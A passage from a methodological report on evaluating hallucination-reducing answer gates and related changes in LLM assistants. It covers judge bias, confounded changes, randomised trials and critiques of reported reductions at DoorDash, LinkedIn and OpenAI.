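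A second judge avoids the zero but can still give a misleading result. Suppose that, like the judge used earlier to estimate the error rate, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong drafts and 5% of the right ones. If the two judges tend to flag the same mistakes, the second might flag 68 of the 70 wrong drafts that the gate withholds but only 12 of the 30 that it releases. Its sensitivity would then be 80% overall but 40% on the wrong drafts that the gate releases.

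Among the 858 released answers, the second judge would flag those 12 and about 41 right ones, or 6.2%. The correction for the judge's mistakes, still using the old sensitivity of 80%, turns this into

(0.062 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 1.6%.

With the correct sensitivity of 40%, the same formula gives the true rate of 3.5%. With the wrong sensitivity, the team would report that errors per released answer had fallen by 84%, when they had fallen by 65%.

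In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), Răduță, Velicu and colleagues expect such overlap because the model that writes the answer and the judge may both accept a wrong passage, such as the outdated page about working abroad. They work for a company that sells a layered alternative, and their figures are only illustrative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that a judge can bias an evaluation when it is more accurate on some parts of the material than on others, and presents a method that can allow for a different error rate in each part. For a gated system, the released and withheld drafts should be separate parts.

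The safest remedy is to have people grade a fresh random sample of released answers. Labellers should get released and withheld drafts in one mixed batch, without seeing the score or the gate's decision. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends similar precautions for judges, and at least one measure that needs no judge, such as clicks. For the assistant, that measure could be how often an employee asks the personnel department the same question within a week.

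Human labels need checking too. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with human labels for a customer-support agent at T-Tech. The labelling software had corrupted currency symbols, and labellers wrongly marked the corruption as the agent's error in 139 of 1,025 answers. If such a fault affects only one group or one period, it can create an apparent drop or hide a real one.

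### Crediting simultaneous changes

Suppose the company replaces the model at the same time as it installs the gate. Errors per question fall from 10% to 2.4%, or 7.6 points. Four measurements show where the drop came from:

| | Without the gate | With the gate | Gate's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10.0% | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| New model | 6.0% | 2.4% | 3.6 points |
| Model's effect | 4.0 points | 0.6 points | |

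If the gate came first, it would account for 7.0 of the 7.6 points and the new model for 0.6. If the model came first, it would account for 4.0 and the gate for 3.6. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the gate and the new model remove many of the same errors. Neither the installation order nor an average of the two splits can establish the gate's share, so the team should publish all four rates. Which figure matters depends on the decision. If the team is keeping the new model, for example, removing the gate would add 3.6 points.

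*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports results for three outdated OpenAI models with a gate, an instruction to abstain, both, and neither. By the paper's own count, the models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of items with neither measure, 18% to 24% with the gate alone, 0% to 6% with the instruction alone, and 0% to 4% with both. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate to the instruction lowered the rate only from 6% to 4%.

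The gate still has advantages over the instruction. The instruction made the two stronger models abstain on 10% of the questions they could have answered, while the gate alone blocked none. On TruthfulQA questions without documents, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained only 62% of the time when instructed to, whereas the gate kept abstention at 98% or more for every model. A gate helps more when the model follows instructions poorly, so a team should measure the gate's effect again whenever it changes models.

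The team can run both models on the same saved questions, score the drafts with the gate and grade them. This fills in all four cells without exposing users to each one. Both models must also search the same documents. For their offline tests, Stoianov and colleagues saved each customer's records as they stood at the time of the conversation, so every version of their agent could retrieve the same information. For the assistant, the team can use a dated copy of the search index.

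Five simultaneous changes produce 32 combinations, too many to grade. A team can sometimes instead estimate the most that a small change could have contributed. Stoianov and colleagues' new agent had one tool that the old bot lacked, and it used that tool in 2.0% of conversations. Even if all of those conversations succeeded only because of the tool, it would account for at most 2 percentage points of the improvement.

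Records of repairs also help show whether the gate caused the drop. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of a customer-service agent at the delivery company Meituan into faults of the model and faults of other components, such as instructions and tools, which staff repair separately. If the personnel department deletes the outdated page while the team is testing a gate, the log should show which answers the deletion affected. *CARE* also keeps the failures used for training apart from the cases used for testing. Similarly, a team shouldn't measure the gate's effect with the same drafts it used to set the threshold.

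### A randomised test

The team can measure what happens after the first answer by switching the gate on for a random half of users and following all users to the end of their cases. It should randomize users rather than individual questions, because an employee who has just seen a notice may word her next question differently or stop asking. If employees often share answers with colleagues, randomizing whole departments separates the two groups better but requires a larger trial.

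The team should score each case by the last answer the employee received, whether from the assistant or a colleague, as right, wrong or missing. A deferral alone should not count as a success. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which tests language models on clinical cases, treats deferral as a non-decision because nobody has validated when it is appropriate, and notes that it can delay care or add to clinicians' work. The team should also record waiting time, staff time and repeat questions, and keep users in their assigned groups for the analysis even if they leave.

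The number of labelled questions needed in each group is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Difference to detect | Labelled questions per group |
|---|---|
| 10% against 3% | About 190 |
| 10% against 3.7% (the gate plus people who err on 5% of deferred questions) | About 250 |
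| 3% against 2% | About 3,800 |

Showing that a gate works therefore takes fairly few graded questions, but showing that a new gate beats a good old one takes many more. The table assumes one question per user. If the team grades five questions from each user and a user's errors are mildly correlated (0.1), it needs 1.4 times as many questions in total.

Running the gate in shadow mode for the group without it makes the test much more efficient, because the team can limit the comparison to cases the gate withheld or would have withheld. Users get a wrong answer in 49% of these cases without the gate (70 of 142), and in 5% with it, when colleagues answer instead. About 20 such cases per group, from roughly 140 questions, would usually be enough to detect that difference. This comparison is valid only for each user's first such case, because the gate may change what people ask afterwards.

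### A customer-support trial

Stoianov and colleagues ran a randomised trial that is a good example of how to measure an effect, although it tested a new agent and not a gate. For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers with questions about its referral programme to either the existing bot, which followed a fixed decision tree, or an agent built on a language model. Each group had about 17,500 conversations.

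| Outcome | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer made contact again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Stoianov and colleagues also tracked repeat contact, because a conversation can close without the customer's problem being solved. Repeat contact fell too, which makes it less likely that the agent was just closing conversations without helping customers. But the gap shrank from 5.2 points at 48 hours to 2.9 at five days, so a shorter follow-up would have overstated the agent's benefit. The small drop in satisfaction could be due to chance. They calculated the uncertainty in the share of closed conversations by resampling customers rather than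 conversations, which accounts for people who wrote more than once.

Trained assessors reviewed random samples from both groups in mixed order, without knowing which system had produced each answer or how the automated judge had scored it. An error category counted only if at least three of five assessors chose it. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments from the new agent, 0.7% contained a critical error, below the 5% limit for accepting the agent.

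Errors fell from 25.9% to 9.3%, and nearly all of the fall came from one category, actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which dropped from 17.1% to 1.5%. This was not a fall in hallucinations. The old bot mostly sent prewritten text, so it had little scope to invent facts. The trial also can't show which part of the new system helped, because the knowledge base, the tools and the model changed together.

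An earlier nine-day trial showed why live outcomes are worth measuring. An automated judge compared two versions of the agent, and rated the one trained to imitate the style of human operators better in 74% of the comparisons it decided. With real customers, however, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, while the other version, which the company later chose, closed 84.4%.

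### When random assignment is impossible

A team that can't randomise can still grade first drafts, so it needs a weaker design only for what happens afterwards, or for a period in which nobody saved the drafts. The designs below run from strongest to weakest:

| Design | Comparison | Rival explanations left open |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout, random order | Departments with the gate and those still waiting, in the same weeks | Changes that affect some departments more than others, answers shared between departments |
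| Staggered rollout, order chosen by managers | The same | Those above, and whatever made managers put a department first |
| Interrupted time series | The rate after the switch and the earlier trend | Anything else that changed at about the same time |
| Plain before-and-after | The average before and the average after | All of the above, and existing trends, seasons and chance |

Suppose the finance department gets the gate first and its error rate falls from 12% to 4%. Over the same weeks, the sales department, which has no gate yet, goes from 10% to 8% because someone repaired several pages. Subtracting the 2-point fall in sales from the 8-point fall in finance gives an estimated gate effect of 6 points. But if the repairs removed a fifth of errors in both departments, finance would have fallen to 9.6% without the gate, and the gate's effect is 5.6 points. The estimate therefore depends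 on whether the repairs lowered both error rates by the same number of points or by the same proportion, which can't be tested with only two departments. Data from more departments and more weeks before the switch would help.

An interrupted time series needs many measurements before and after the gate is installed. Suppose the error rate has been falling by 0.2 points a week as staff repair the index, and the team installs a gate that has no effect. The average over the next ten weeks will be 2 points lower than over the previous ten. A before-and-after comparison would make the gate appear to have caused this drop, while a time series would show the earlier trend continuing at the same rate. But if the team also introduced a new model that week, a time series could not separate its effect from the gate's.

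Chance is especially likely to mislead a team that installs a gate because of a bad week. If a team grades 200 answers a week and the true error rate is always 10%, the measured rate will be 14% or more in about two weeks a year. If the team installs a gate after a 14% week, the measured rate will probably return to about 10% even if the gate is useless, which would look like a relative drop of nearly 30%.

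After T-Tech's eight-day trial, the new agent closed 84.4% to 87.8% of conversations each week without an operator, compared with 80.8% during the trial. Stoianov and colleagues treat this comparison as purely descriptive because the mix of customers may have changed. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by running the old and new models at the same time and reporting the gap in user satisfaction between them. A seasonal or policy change that affects both models equally doesn't change that gap.

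Airbnb could not randomly assign a tool that automates part of its operations staff's work, and the groups would have been too small in any case. Its method, Artificial Counterfactual Estimation, uses machine learning to estimate what random assignment would have shown. Such a model can adjust for recorded differences between staff, but unrecorded ones, such as enthusiasm for new tools, can still bias the result.

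### Changing the judge

If some of the evidence comes from a judge, the team should check whether the conclusion holds under a different one. At Airbnb, Saberidokht writes in *From weeks to a day*, her team considers a difference meaningful only if it holds when they rotate judges, change versions of the metric and regroup the samples. She thinks a statistically significant difference is not worth acting on if it reverses under another judge. Airbnb's judge drifts by about 1% between runs on the same data, and the improvements the company looks for are often only 1% to 3%. Drift of that size could explain a fall from 3% to 2%, but very little of a fall from 10% to 3%.

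Airbnb now stores each judgment and reuses it when the same judge is given the same answer and metric. This removes the variation between runs but makes any mistake permanent, so the team still needs the second judge.

Stoianov and colleagues had four judges score the same answers from two of their agents, one trained to imitate a stronger model and the other the version that the company chose. The judges flagged answers that the evidence did not support and answers that broke the company's rules:

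| Judge | Imitation-trained agent | Chosen agent | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 8.6% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 1.7% | 67% |

All four judges rated the chosen agent higher, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the size of the improvement depends on the judge. A company could report a reduction of about a third or two thirds from the same answers. The two OpenAI judges gave similar figures, so a useful check needs a judge from a different developer.

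Other tests gave similar results. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) re-scored saved outputs from two methods of improving prompts, and the method that scored higher under the original judge also scored higher under judges from other model families. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), which evaluates machine-written exam questions, a difference between question formats remained after the judge was changed, but the judges barely agreed on which questions to accept (a kappa of about 0.13). The paper therefore warns against reading its acceptance rate as a measured defect rate. A second judge can support the claim that the gate helped, but measuring the size of the drop requires human labels.

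### The evidence to ask for

Anyone assessing a claim that a gate reduced hallucinations should ask for:

- the numbers of right and wrong drafts among both released and withheld answers, from a random sample of live questions, with margins of error
- the result of withholding the same number of drafts at random
- human labels on released answers, from people who saw neither the score nor the gate's decision, on drafts that the team did not use to set the threshold
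- error rates with and without the gate for both the old and the new version of anything else that changed, or an upper limit on that change's effect
- a dated list of changes to the model, prompt, documents, grading rules and judge during the test
- proof that the switch works, using a draft known to be wrong
- for claims about users, a comparison by randomly assigned user that follows each case to its end and includes colleagues' answers and people who gave up
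- for any figure from a judge, the same figure from another developer's judge, and both judges' error rates on released answers
- the analysis plan, with proof that the team wrote it before seeing the results.

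## Reductions reported in experiments and deployed systems

Researchers and companies have reported reductions in hallucinations ranging from about a third to more than 98%. The figures are hard to compare because some measure false answers and others measure unsupported ones, and many are reported without the accompanying drop in the share of questions answered. Three controlled experiments provide most of the counts needed to judge their results but didn't involve live users, while the company reports describe live services but mostly omit those counts.

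### A gate, an instruction, and both

The comparison of a gate, an instruction to abstain, both and neither in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* used 50 hand-written questions, ten in each of five groups:

- questions whose documents contain the answer
- questions with no document, or one that lacks the answer
- questions with two sources that contradict each other
- questions whose documents cover the right topic but lack the answer
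- unanswerable questions that come with a demand for a confident answer.

The system should answer only the questions in the first group. Any answer to a question in the other four groups counts as a hallucination, which here means an unsupported statement.

The gate withholds an answer if the average of three measures, each between 0 and 1, is below 0.45. The measures are the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority, the overlap in wording between the answer and the answer to a paraphrased question, and the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents.

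Converting the published percentages to counts shows what happened to the 50 questions. Those not in the table got no answer.

| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 right, 19 hallucinated | 10 right, 15 hallucinated | 10 right, 25 hallucinated |
| Gate | 10 right, 10 hallucinated | 10 right, 9 hallucinated | 10 right, 12 hallucinated |
| Instruction | 9 right, 0 hallucinated | 9 right, 0 hallucinated | 9 right, 3 hallucinated |
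| Both | 9 right, 0 hallucinated | 9 right, 0 hallucinated | 9 right, 2 hallucinated |

The gate alone removed 40% to 52% of hallucinations without losing a right answer. The instruction alone removed 88% to 100% and lost one right answer per model. Adding the gate to the instruction changed the result for one question with one outdated model, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that both mechanisms were needed for near-zero hallucination, but the instruction alone was enough for two of the three models.

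Most of the gate's misses came from questions whose sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each hallucinated on seven of those ten questions despite the gate. The models picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in the document's words, so all three measures were fairly high. Similarly, if the company's assistant retrieved both the old page and the new one, it might answer "20 days" every time, and this gate would release that answer.

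In a stress test on 100 TruthfulQA questions, the gate abstained at least 98% of the time. The test supplied no documents and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. Without documents the third measure is always zero, so even an answer that all three samples agree on needs a wording overlap of at least 0.35 to pass. A rule that withheld every answer when the search returned nothing would have scored 100%. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the score can identify wrong answers.

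Of the 50 questions, 40 had no acceptable answer. That share is far higher than most services receive, so the percentages don't apply to live traffic. The sample is also small, so even with no hallucinations on those 40 questions, the true rate could still be about 7%. Using both mechanisms takes about 22 model calls per question. The paper presents the design as a research demonstration rather than a finished product.

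### Prompts that reward abstention

*I-CALM* tests a prompt instead of a separate gate. The prompt instructs the model to state its confidence and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also includes a scoring scheme that gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scheme, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the model is more than 70% likely to be right.

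Whenever the model abstained, the researchers then asked for its best guess. Grading these guesses shows what the abstentions cost, much as grading withheld drafts does for a gate. The main test used GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. The model had no documents, and the errors are false answers. The published rates imply these outcomes per 1,000 questions:

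| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Errors per released answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 453 | 517 | 30 | 53.3% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 | 22.0% |
| *I-CALM* prompt | 364 | 200 | 436 | 35.5% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 382 | 182 | 436 | 32.3% |

Compared with the plain question, the *I-CALM* prompt lowered errors per question by 61% and errors per released answer by 33%, almost entirely by replacing wrong answers with abstentions. It didn't improve the model's underlying accuracy. Counting forced guesses, the model was wrong on about 55% of all questions with *I-CALM* and 54% with the plain question. With *I-CALM*, the model abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right.

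The last row is for an ordinary gate, which ranks the answers by the model's stated confidence and releases the top 56%. At the same coverage, it released 18 fewer wrong answers and 18 more right ones than the *I-CALM* prompt, a difference larger than the margins of error. Stated confidence can therefore be useful with a capable model, although it was nearly worthless in Alves and Vermeersch's test of a 2-billion-parameter one.

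The paper's headline result is that its prompt beats this threshold by 28.7% on catch rate minus false-block rate, averaged over three models. The prompt did 8% worse than the threshold with GPT-5 mini, 16% better with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 78% better with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The GPT-5 mini and Gemini results are more relevant to a team using a recent model.

Removing any one part of the prompt changed how often GPT-5 mini answered and how often it was wrong. Without the scoring scheme, it answered 76% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. Removing the request for a confidence figure instead lowered the share of questions answered to 25%. Only 26% of those answers were wrong, but the model withheld many more correct answers.

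The announced points don't work as a threshold that an operator can set, so an operator who needs a particular error rate has to enforce it outside the prompt. In a version without the principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. A model that maximised its points would then answer only when more than 99% sure, but the share of wrong answers among those released barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. The researchers also raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, more than even a correct answer would earn. The model became more cautious, but it still released 68% of the answers it would have got right.

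### A gate compared with training to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decide when to abstain. One method, TruthRL, awards a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such models with a gate on the original model, without this training. They adjusted the gate's threshold until it released the same share of answers as the trained model, so neither could benefit from answering fewer questions.

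At equal coverage, a method can have fewer errors only if it gives better answers or withholds more of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects exactly:

errors per released answer = *e*/*c* − *a* − *d*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

Here *e* is the original model's error rate and *c* is the coverage. The term *a* is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of released answers. The term *d* is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

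For the gate in the example of 1,000 questions, *e* is 0.10, *c* is 0.858 and *d* is 70/142. A gate doesn't change any answers, so *a* is zero, and the formula gives 0.117 − 0.082 = 0.035, or 3.5%. If training also corrected ten errors, the rate would fall to 20/858, or 2.3%, even though the system would be no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

The experiment covered three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, again without documents. On average, the original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined by a gate using semantic entropy. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because its training also improved its answers, which lowered the error rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points.

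Zhang and colleagues then trained the original models for accuracy alone and added a gate, which used a probe's output as its score. The table shows errors per released answer, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. R-Tuning trains a model on examples labelled "I don't know", and UCPO adjusts the rewards during training.

| Trained to abstain | Coverage | Errors of the trained model | Gate on the original model | Gate on the accuracy-trained model |
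|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A gate on the original model made fewer errors than two of the three trained models. To beat the third, TruthRL, the gate had to be combined with accuracy training, and the margin was still small. Across three versions of TruthRL, the combination led by an average of 1.5 points, entirely because of a 5.1-point lead on Qwen3-8B. It trailed by 0.3 points on the other two models.

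The gate has a clearer advantage in controlling coverage, because an operator can set it to almost any coverage without retraining the model that answers. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine cases. But accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe refitted to the trained model stayed much more reliable, so a team that changes its model should refit the score as well as the threshold.

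One language model graded answers during training and a different one, gpt-oss-20b, graded the test answers, which reduces the risk that the models only learned to satisfy their grader. This is the most careful of the three experiments, but even its best combination left more than a fifth of released answers wrong. It is stronger evidence for using a gate in place of special training than for any particular size of reduction.

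### DoorDash's two reductions of 90%

*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the delivery company DoorDash checks a chatbot's draft answers before sending them to couriers. The chatbot answers couriers' questions from help articles. Software first compares each draft with successive segments of the relevant articles, and a draft that closely matches a segment goes straight to the courier. A language model then checks whether the remaining drafts are grounded in the articles, consistent with the conversation and compliant with company policy. DoorDash had tried a more sophisticated check, but it was slow and too expensive.

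When a draft fails, the system can try again, but this adds more delay. Jia and colleagues suggest passing these cases to human agents instead, because relatively few responses are problematic.

This gate withholds a draft only if it fails both checks. If the similarity check flagged 80% of wrong drafts and the language model rejected 90% of those, the gate would catch 72%. For the gate to catch 90%, each check would have to catch about 95% of the wrong drafts it receives. Requiring both checks to fail also means that fewer right drafts are blocked. If the first check flagged 30% of them and the second rejected 10% of those, the gate would block only 3%. The main risk is a wrong draft that looks like an article. A sentence copied from a help page with one wrong number would probably pass the similarity check, so the language model would never check it.

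Jia and colleagues report that the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't give the hallucination rate before or after, the denominator, the share of conversations passed to people, or who or what graded the responses, and they don't describe a comparison group. They define hallucinations as responses that are unrelated, or only partly related, to the help articles, so the 90% figure presumably covers unsupported answers rather than false ones.

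A 90% reduction is hard to judge without knowing the coverage, because very different gates could achieve it. In the example of 1,000 questions, a threshold of 0.80 cuts wrong answers by 84% and leaves 24% of questions unanswered, while a threshold of 0.90 cuts them by 94% and leaves 43% unanswered. An ordinary gate could reach 90% by sending roughly a third of its questions to staff, while a much better one might send 10%. The remark that few responses are problematic suggests that DoorDash's coverage stayed high, but it isn't a measurement.

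Other changes may have contributed. The same post describes, without dates, work on the help articles, the search and the prompts, and a set of tests that blocks faulty prompt changes. The post is good evidence that a large company found a two-stage gate practical to run on live traffic, but outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

DoorDash reported a second 90% reduction sixteen months later, this time from changing the model's context (the text it receives with each question) rather than from a gate. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* that reviewers noticed the company's support chatbot misreading data fields and suggesting policies that didn't exist. The team suspected that the raw logs in the context were causing these errors, so they added a layer called the case state, which condenses the logs into a structured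 summary.

To test this, Warne and colleagues built scenarios from conversations that had gone wrong. A language model played the customer, and an LLM judge checked whether the chatbot had hallucinated. They compared the judge with human labels and revised its prompt until its precision and recall passed an undisclosed threshold. They then tried dozens of versions of the summary, because some left out essential details and others still contained too much. Hallucinations in the simulations fell by 90%, and they state that the result carried over to production.

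The team strengthened the design by measuring the old system on the same scenarios and checking the judge against human labels. But the 90% fall was measured on scenarios chosen from past failures, so the fall in live traffic may be smaller. If those kinds of failure caused half of all hallucinations, a 90% fall in them would cut the total by 45%. The team also chose the best of dozens of versions using one judge and one set of scenarios, which tends to exaggerate the gain because some versions will suit that judge and those scenarios by chance.

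The post doesn't include the production figure, which would settle both doubts. DoorDash normally introduces such changes through an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version, but Warne and colleagues give no result from one. Sample size also matters. They mention running more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes. If hallucinations fell from 20 in 200 conversations to 2 in 200, the new rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, and the reduction from about 64% to 97%, even if the old rate were known exactly.

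Nobody should combine the two results into a 99% reduction. They cover different systems, and the second reduction came from improving the drafts themselves.

### LinkedIn's simulations and trial

In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) replayed 100 past support conversations, several times each, through four versions of a support assistant. GPT-4.1 counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles didn't support.

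| Version | Hallucinated responses | Complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval and drafting | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Agent that reasons between searches | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Agent using OpenAI's tool interface | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full support agent | Under 0.1% | 87.8% |

The full agent reduced hallucinations by more than 98% compared with basic retrieval. It also gave complete responses more often, which suggests that the reduction didn't come from refusing more questions. This looks unlike the effect of a gate, which can't make answers more complete.

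Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to explicit constraints in the drafting instructions, which make the agent rely on the retrieved articles and suppress what the model learned in training. They don't describe a component that scores each draft and withholds the weak ones, though the company has release gates for new prompts and search settings.

The full agent has constraints that the simpler versions lack, but it also uses prompts that an automated search refined over several generations by combining and altering the best candidates. To isolate the constraints' effect, LinkedIn would need to run the full agent without them and the basic version with them. The simulation includes neither test, so their role is plausible but unproven.

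The figure of under 0.1% is also more precise than 100 conversations can support. Even if none of the 100 ever produced a hallucination, as many as 3% of conversations in general could still produce one. Running the same conversations many times shows how consistently the agent handles them, but doesn't test it on new questions.

Using GPT-4.1 to grade the simulation probably favours the full agent, because LinkedIn's system also uses GPT-4.1's scores to improve its prompts. In a separate check on 100 chats, the automated evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time. Three reviewers made those labels without knowing which system had produced the response, and agreed with one another 92% of the time. With 13% disagreement, the automated evaluation can't by itself establish a rate below one in a thousand. The drop from about 5% is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

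LinkedIn also ran a two-week trial on live traffic. It randomly assigned half of users to the original assistant and half to the new one:

| Outcome | Original | New |
|---|---|---|
| Product questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellation requests completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Cases sent to the correct team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

The first two outcomes are based on more than 40,000 conversations per comparison, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. The third is based on 356 labelled decisions in each group. Customer satisfaction and the rate at which users asked for a person did not get worse. The new assistant combined evolved prompts, a different use of search and continuous evaluation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate their effects.

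The trial did not measure hallucinations, and a case resolved without a person may still have ended with a wrong answer. If the hallucination rates in live traffic were really 5.3% and 0.1%, grading only about 150 randomly chosen responses from each group would usually have been enough to detect the difference.

### OpenAI's reduction from a new model

When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it reported fewer hallucinations but did not mention an answer gate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that, in internal evaluations, the new model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also produced 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.3 Instant is the natural comparison because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant,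 according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

The announcement doesn't include the starting rates or the number of prompts. It also doesn't specify whether "fewer hallucinated claims" means a smaller share of claims or a smaller count. The two could differ because OpenAI also describes the new model's responses as shorter. If they contained 20% fewer claims, a 52.5% fall in the count of hallucinated claims would mean a fall of about 41% in the share of claims that were hallucinated. OpenAI says the shorter answers lose no substance, but the announcement doesn't include a count of correct claims.

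OpenAI also says the new model is better at deciding when to search the web, so some of the improvement may come from better use of sources. These caveats don't cast doubt on the reduction as a comparison of two products, but they mean it isn't evidence about gates.

### The missing live test of a gate

DoorDash, LinkedIn and OpenAI do not report turning on an answer gate for a random group of users, or running one in shadow mode and grading the drafts it would have withheld. A brief search of preprints found no such test at any other live question-answering service, though companies may have run tests without publishing them.

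Wu's monitor comes closest, but it doesn't block answers, and it raised no alarms in enforcing mode that could be checked. In offline tests, its fixed rules caught all six cases based on known failures and raised no false alarms on four clean ones, but they missed all four cases of a new kind. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left no sign in the output that such a monitor could detect. A gate tested only on past errors could likewise do well in testing but miss new kinds of error.

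*Crystalyse* (2025) describes "shadow validation" for an agent that designs materials. The test runs the agent on eight prepared scenarios, with and without its safety features, and sorts the numbers it produces into tool results, reasonable assumptions and possible hallucinations. The comparison is sound, but it is less like a live test than its name suggests because it doesn't use users' requests.

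*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) presents a system for production use that is stricter on subjects such as medicine and more lenient on creative writing. The paper compares the system with no abstention, fixed rules and a single uncertainty threshold, using the same language model throughout. However, all the tests were offline and mainly concerned filtering unsafe content.

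Random assignment itself is feasible, since both LinkedIn and T-Tech managed it for whole support systems.

The table sets each result against the evidence behind it.

| Result | What changed | Compared with | Errors divided by | Coverage | Grader | Live users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*: 40–52% fewer | Gate | Same questions without it | All questions | Given, no right answers lost | Labels prepared with the questions | No |
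| *I-CALM*: 33% fewer | Prompt | Same questions, plain prompt | Released answers | Given, fell from 97% to 56% | Reference answers | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: 26.0% against 26.9% | Accuracy training and a gate | TruthRL | Released answers | Matched | gpt-oss-20b | No |
| Jia and colleagues: 90% fewer | Gate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Warne and colleagues: 90% fewer | Summary of the case | Old system, same scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | Judge checked against people | Reported to hold, no figures |
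| Wang and colleagues, simulation: over 98% fewer | Constraints, prompts and other parts | Simpler versions, same conversations | All responses | Not stated, completeness rose | GPT-4.1 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, trial: hallucinations not measured | Whole assistant | Randomly assigned users | Does not apply | More cases resolved without a person | Does not apply | Yes |
| OpenAI: 52.5% fewer | Model | Previous model | Unclear | Not stated | Internal evaluation | No |
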